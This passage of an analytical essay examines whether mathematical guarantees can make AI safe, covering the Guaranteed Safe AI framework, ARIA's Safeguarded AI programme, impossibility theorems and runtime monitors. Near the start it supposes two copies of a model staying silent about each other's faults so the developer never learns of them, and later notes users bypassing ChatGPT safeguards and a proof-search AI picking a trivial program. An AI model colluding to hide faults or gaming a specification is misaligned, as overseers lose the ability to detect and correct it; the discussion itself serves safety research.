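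Now suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. The updateless agent would have to choose its policy as if it hadn't yet calculated the digit, but it isn't clear which other mathematical facts it should treat as unknown. Demski and Garrabrant list this combination of updateless choice and logical uncertainty as an open problem.

Whether a proof about oversight holds could depend on the agents' decision theory. Suppose a developer has two copies of a model check each other's work, and each finds a fault in the other's. Their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which reporting the fault counts as defecting and staying silent counts as cooperating. A proof that treats the copies' choices as independent would show that each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But if the copies follow evidential or functional decision theory, both would stay silent, and the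 developer would never hear about the faults.

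## Can these guarantees be carried over to real AI systems?

A theorem about an agent applies to a deployed system only if the system and its surroundings fit the theorem's assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for showing that they do. Its coauthors include Bengio, Russell, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark. They compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

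### Guaranteed safe AI

The framework has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can inspect. That evidence may be a proof that the system always complies, an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, or an estimate of this limit that becomes exact with unlimited computing power. The AI system can be a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

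Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one doesn't correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
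|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
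| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures, based on outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, using internal states too |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
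| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example by modeling its own sensors rigorously and the people around it much more roughly.

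### A translated program

One of the framework's eight examples uses a language model to translate software from C into Rust. Small mistakes in C can corrupt a computer's memory, and Rust prevents many such mistakes.

Suppose a C function takes two whole-number sensor readings, a and b, and returns (a + b)/2, rounded down. The computer can't store a number of 2³² or more, so if the sum is too large, C subtracts 2³² from it and continues. A language model proposes a Rust function that halves each reading, rounds both halves down and adds them, then adds 1 if both readings were odd.

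1. The world model is that both readings are below 2³¹, and that an attacker can choose readings in this range but can't alter the computer's memory.
2. The specification is that both functions return the same number for every permitted pair of readings, and that the Rust function never touches memory it shouldn't.
3. The verifier is a program that checks a proof of this.

The proof is short. Both readings are below 2³¹, so their sum is below 2³² and C never subtracts anything. We can write a as 2m + r and b as 2n + s, where r and s are each 0 or 1. Half the sum is then m + n + (r + s)/2, which rounds down to m + n, or equals m + n + 1 if r and s are both 1. The Rust function returns exactly that, and it can't misuse memory because it only does arithmetic on two numbers. The proof covers all 2⁶² permitted pairs, which would take about 146 years to test at a billion per second.

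The guarantee can fail if the world model is false, and it covers only what the specification requires. If a faulty sensor sends 3 billion twice, the world model is false, and the C function returns 852,516,352 while the Rust function returns 3 billion. The Rust answer is the correct average, but the specification required a faithful copy of the C function, including its bugs. A function that always returns 0 would have met a specification that required only the safe use of memory. An attacker might also interfere with the hardware, which this world model rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems in this way.

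### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple launched the programme in 2024. The original plan was to build a *gatekeeper* that would allow powerful AI to run systems such as energy networks only with mathematical guarantees, and to encourage agreement that developers should deploy such AI only behind one.

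ARIA has since dropped two parts of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialized machine learning. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the latest general models had repeatedly exceeded expectations, so many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA then dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

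The programme runs until the end of 2027, and most of what it has produced so far is groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects meant to produce a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. One of them was Kosoy's learning-theoretic research, which ARIA now lists as closed. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The main product, an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, is still under development. ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper controlling a real system.

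ARIA is now inviting teams to build security software whose most important properties have machine-checked proofs. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where attackers failed to break formally verified components on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. The proofs took so much labour that the method didn't spread to larger systems, and Ammann hopes that AI will change this.

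The new focus is sensible because software needs a much simpler world model than a power grid does. But it also means the programme will provide less evidence about whether a guarantee can cover a general AI system acting in the physical world.

### Approximating the posterior

The framework allows a distribution over world models, so it can use the Bayesian guarantees from earlier sections. Those guarantees assume exact posteriors, which a real system would have to approximate. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways to approximate them.

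Bengio and colleagues suggested using *amortized inference* for their guardrail. In this method, a neural network learns in advance to estimate the posterior. A generative flow network, for example, builds a theory piece by piece, and training adjusts it until its probability of producing each theory is close to that theory's posterior probability.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps a population of candidate theories. It gives more weight to the candidates that predicted each new observation well, and periodically replaces poor candidates with copies or variants of good ones. The result approaches the exact posterior as the population grows. The network can also suggest candidates, and the surviving candidates can help train the network.

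Neither method shows how far the current estimate is from the truth. If a sampler draws theories independently from the exact posterior, a thousand draws will miss a theory with a probability of one in a thousand about 37% of the time. In the first section, the posterior probability of a true theory with a 20-bit program could fall to about one in 21 million. The sampler would then need about 63 million draws for a 95% chance of finding that theory, which might be the only one that predicts a catastrophe.

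Research on ordinary neural networks offers some encouragement. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn yes-or-no functions. Networks with random weights were far more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, a preference similar to that of the Solomonoff prior. Mingard and colleagues accurately predicted the outcome of normal training by combining this built-in prior with how well each function fitted the data. So training may work roughly like Bayesian inference with a preference for simplicity, at least on small problems. But a trained network is only one function, and a guardrail must also account for the other functions that fit the data.

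### What an error does to a bound

The effect of an approximation error depends on how the guardrail uses the posterior. Suppose the approximate posterior puts up to 1% of the total probability on the wrong theories. A risk estimate that averages over the theories is then off by at most one percentage point. This error is harmless if the estimated risk is 30%, but if the estimated risk is 0.1%, the exact average could be as high as 1.1%.

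An error in the posterior can affect a guardrail much more if it uses the highest risk in a plausible set instead of the average risk. In the earlier example with four theories and α at 0.04, the highest risk was 0.5 because the set included theory C, which had a posterior of 0.08. If a network wrongly shifts 0.05 of posterior probability from C to theory A, C drops out of the set and the highest risk falls to 0.02, while the average falls only from about 0.05 to 0.03.

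Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

An agent that takes ten actions a second takes 36,000 in an hour. With ε at one in 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 2.7% chance of a safe hour. To guarantee a 99% chance, ε would have to be below about one in 3.6 million. The agent may be much safer than the proof shows, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

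### What impossibility results exclude

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out guarantees for advanced AI. Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, no single test can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Nayebi's result that no program can check every agent for rule-breaking is closely related.

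A developer needs a proof for only one program, not a test that works for every program, and can discard any program that lacks a proof. Suppose a neural network with billions of parameters proposes a motor speed as a whole number. The last line of the program compares the proposal with 100 and sends the smaller number to the motor. The program therefore never sends a speed above 100, and the proof doesn't depend on anything inside the network. However, this limit also prevents the motor from going faster when it should.

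Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses several limits of this kind to argue that complete control of a superintelligent system is unattainable. Complete control here means that people can predict everything the system does and that it always meets its safety requirements. The motor program shows that a system can meet its safety requirements without being fully predictable. People can know that it will never send a speed above 100 even if nobody can predict which speeds it will send.

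In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but listed some for a user who claimed to be the likely victim. They asked whether a sufficiently capable AI could always find advice that helps victims without helping bullies.

In their model, a defender and an attacker play a single round of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI with no such limit gives advice. Mattsson and colleagues prove that the following can't all be true:

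- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
- The advice is public and doesn't depend on who is asking.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve large systems of linear equations as well as every problem the defender can solve. It doesn't cover games with certain exact ties. The hard part of such a game is finding which moves belong in the best strategies. Once the attacker knows the defender's strategy, he only has to solve linear equations to find a strategy of his own that makes her moves all equally good for her. The result is interesting only if finding a best strategy from scratch is harder than solving such equations, which researchers believe but haven't proved.

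In another version, the players lack information instead of computing power. Suppose a treasure is in one of two places and each player searches one. If both choose correctly, they split it. With no advice, each gets half the treasure on average. Telling only the defender where the treasure is raises her average share to 3/4, but telling both players leaves it at 1/2. In a different game, the AI can raise the defender's average from 1/2 to 3/4 by publicly revealing some facts and withholding others.

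An AI that aims to help can even do harm when the game isn't purely competitive. In one example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that can prove the defender's strength will do so whenever she is strong, because this deters the attacker. The attacker then treats silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, for an average of −3.5.

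These theorems show that some specifications are impossible to meet, not that verification itself is limited. A verifier could never approve a system as meeting one of these specifications. The main theorem also requires perfect help in every game, and doesn't show how much protection an AI could provide by being slightly less helpful. Mattsson and colleagues suggest dropping the last condition where possible, for example by vetting users before giving them access.

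### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main practical objection is about the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the worst threats from AI involve people, diseases and machines. Engineers used formal verification to rule out software bugs on the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80%.

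Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that allows the synthesis of a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful uses is provably low. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the biology that such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress".

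A narrower specification avoids this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. A proof would need a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no simulation of the body. It wouldn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

Ammann replies to Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be true but needn't be exact. The model can allow for more possibilities than will occur. Engineers call this a *sound overapproximation*. Suppose a car moving at 5 metres per second can stop in one second over 2.5 metres, and the world model says only that pedestrians never move faster than 3 metres per second. If the car starts braking whenever someone is within 5.5 metres, it will always stop before reaching them. The proof doesn't require predicting where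 anyone will walk, but it fails if someone runs faster than 3 metres per second.

This works because there is a useful limit on how fast people move. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how people respond to what they read. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model includes every possible reaction to a chatbot's answer, any answer could lead to disaster and the verifier can't approve one, but a narrower model may be false. The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent faces the same choice when deciding how much a credal set should include.

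Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, give three broader replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee correspondingly. Second, any other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible.

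The last reply is the weakest. A dangerous system might succeed by trial and error, without a model that predicts accurately far in advance, or it might have a good model that people can't read. A guarantee also has to hold every time, so a single successful attack is enough to break it.

A system can also watch for signs that its world model is wrong. Ammann describes a *runtime monitor* that compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup if they disagree. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could return the system to safety from any state the main controller might reach in the next couple of steps. Monitoring seems useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is true, and the monitor checks the model. This seems to answer another critic, who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed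 Safe AI* that monitoring is an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. The more serious limitation is that a backup needs a safe state to return to. A car can reach one by stopping, but a chatbot that has given someone instructions for making a weapon can't take them back.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building systems from simple components that come with proofs down to the physical level, including sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Dickson thinks buyers would still need continuous physical inspections, and Ammann's 2026 thesis lists the problem as unsolved.

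### Cheaper proofs

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialized labour, but they expected AI to do much of this work. AI was already starting to write proofs in mathematics. That year AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, solved three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

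A program of a few hundred lines can check such a proof, however long it is and whatever system wrote it. So an untrusted AI could write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, and people would need to trust only the checker, the specification and the world model.

Olympiad problems are well suited to this because they have precise statements. Even so, people had to translate them into Lean before AlphaProof could start. No one has precisely stated what it would mean for a general assistant to do no harm. Ammann argues that as proofs become easier, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models, and the evidence so far fits that prediction.

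AI may still help with the other components. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs, criticize proposed specifications and find cases where two specifications conflict. In the translation example, an AI could show an engineer that "copy the C function" and "return the true average" give different answers for two readings of 3 billion. The engineer could then decide which was intended. Deciding whether a piece of advice would harm someone is harder, because reviewers may disagree or miss the harm. There is no comparable evidence that accurate world models or good specifications have become much easier to produce.

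Making proofs easier to produce also makes a careless specification more dangerous. An AI that searches for any program it can prove correct may settle on the easiest one. If the specification for the sensor function covers only memory, the easiest program could be one that always returns 0, and its proof would be valid.
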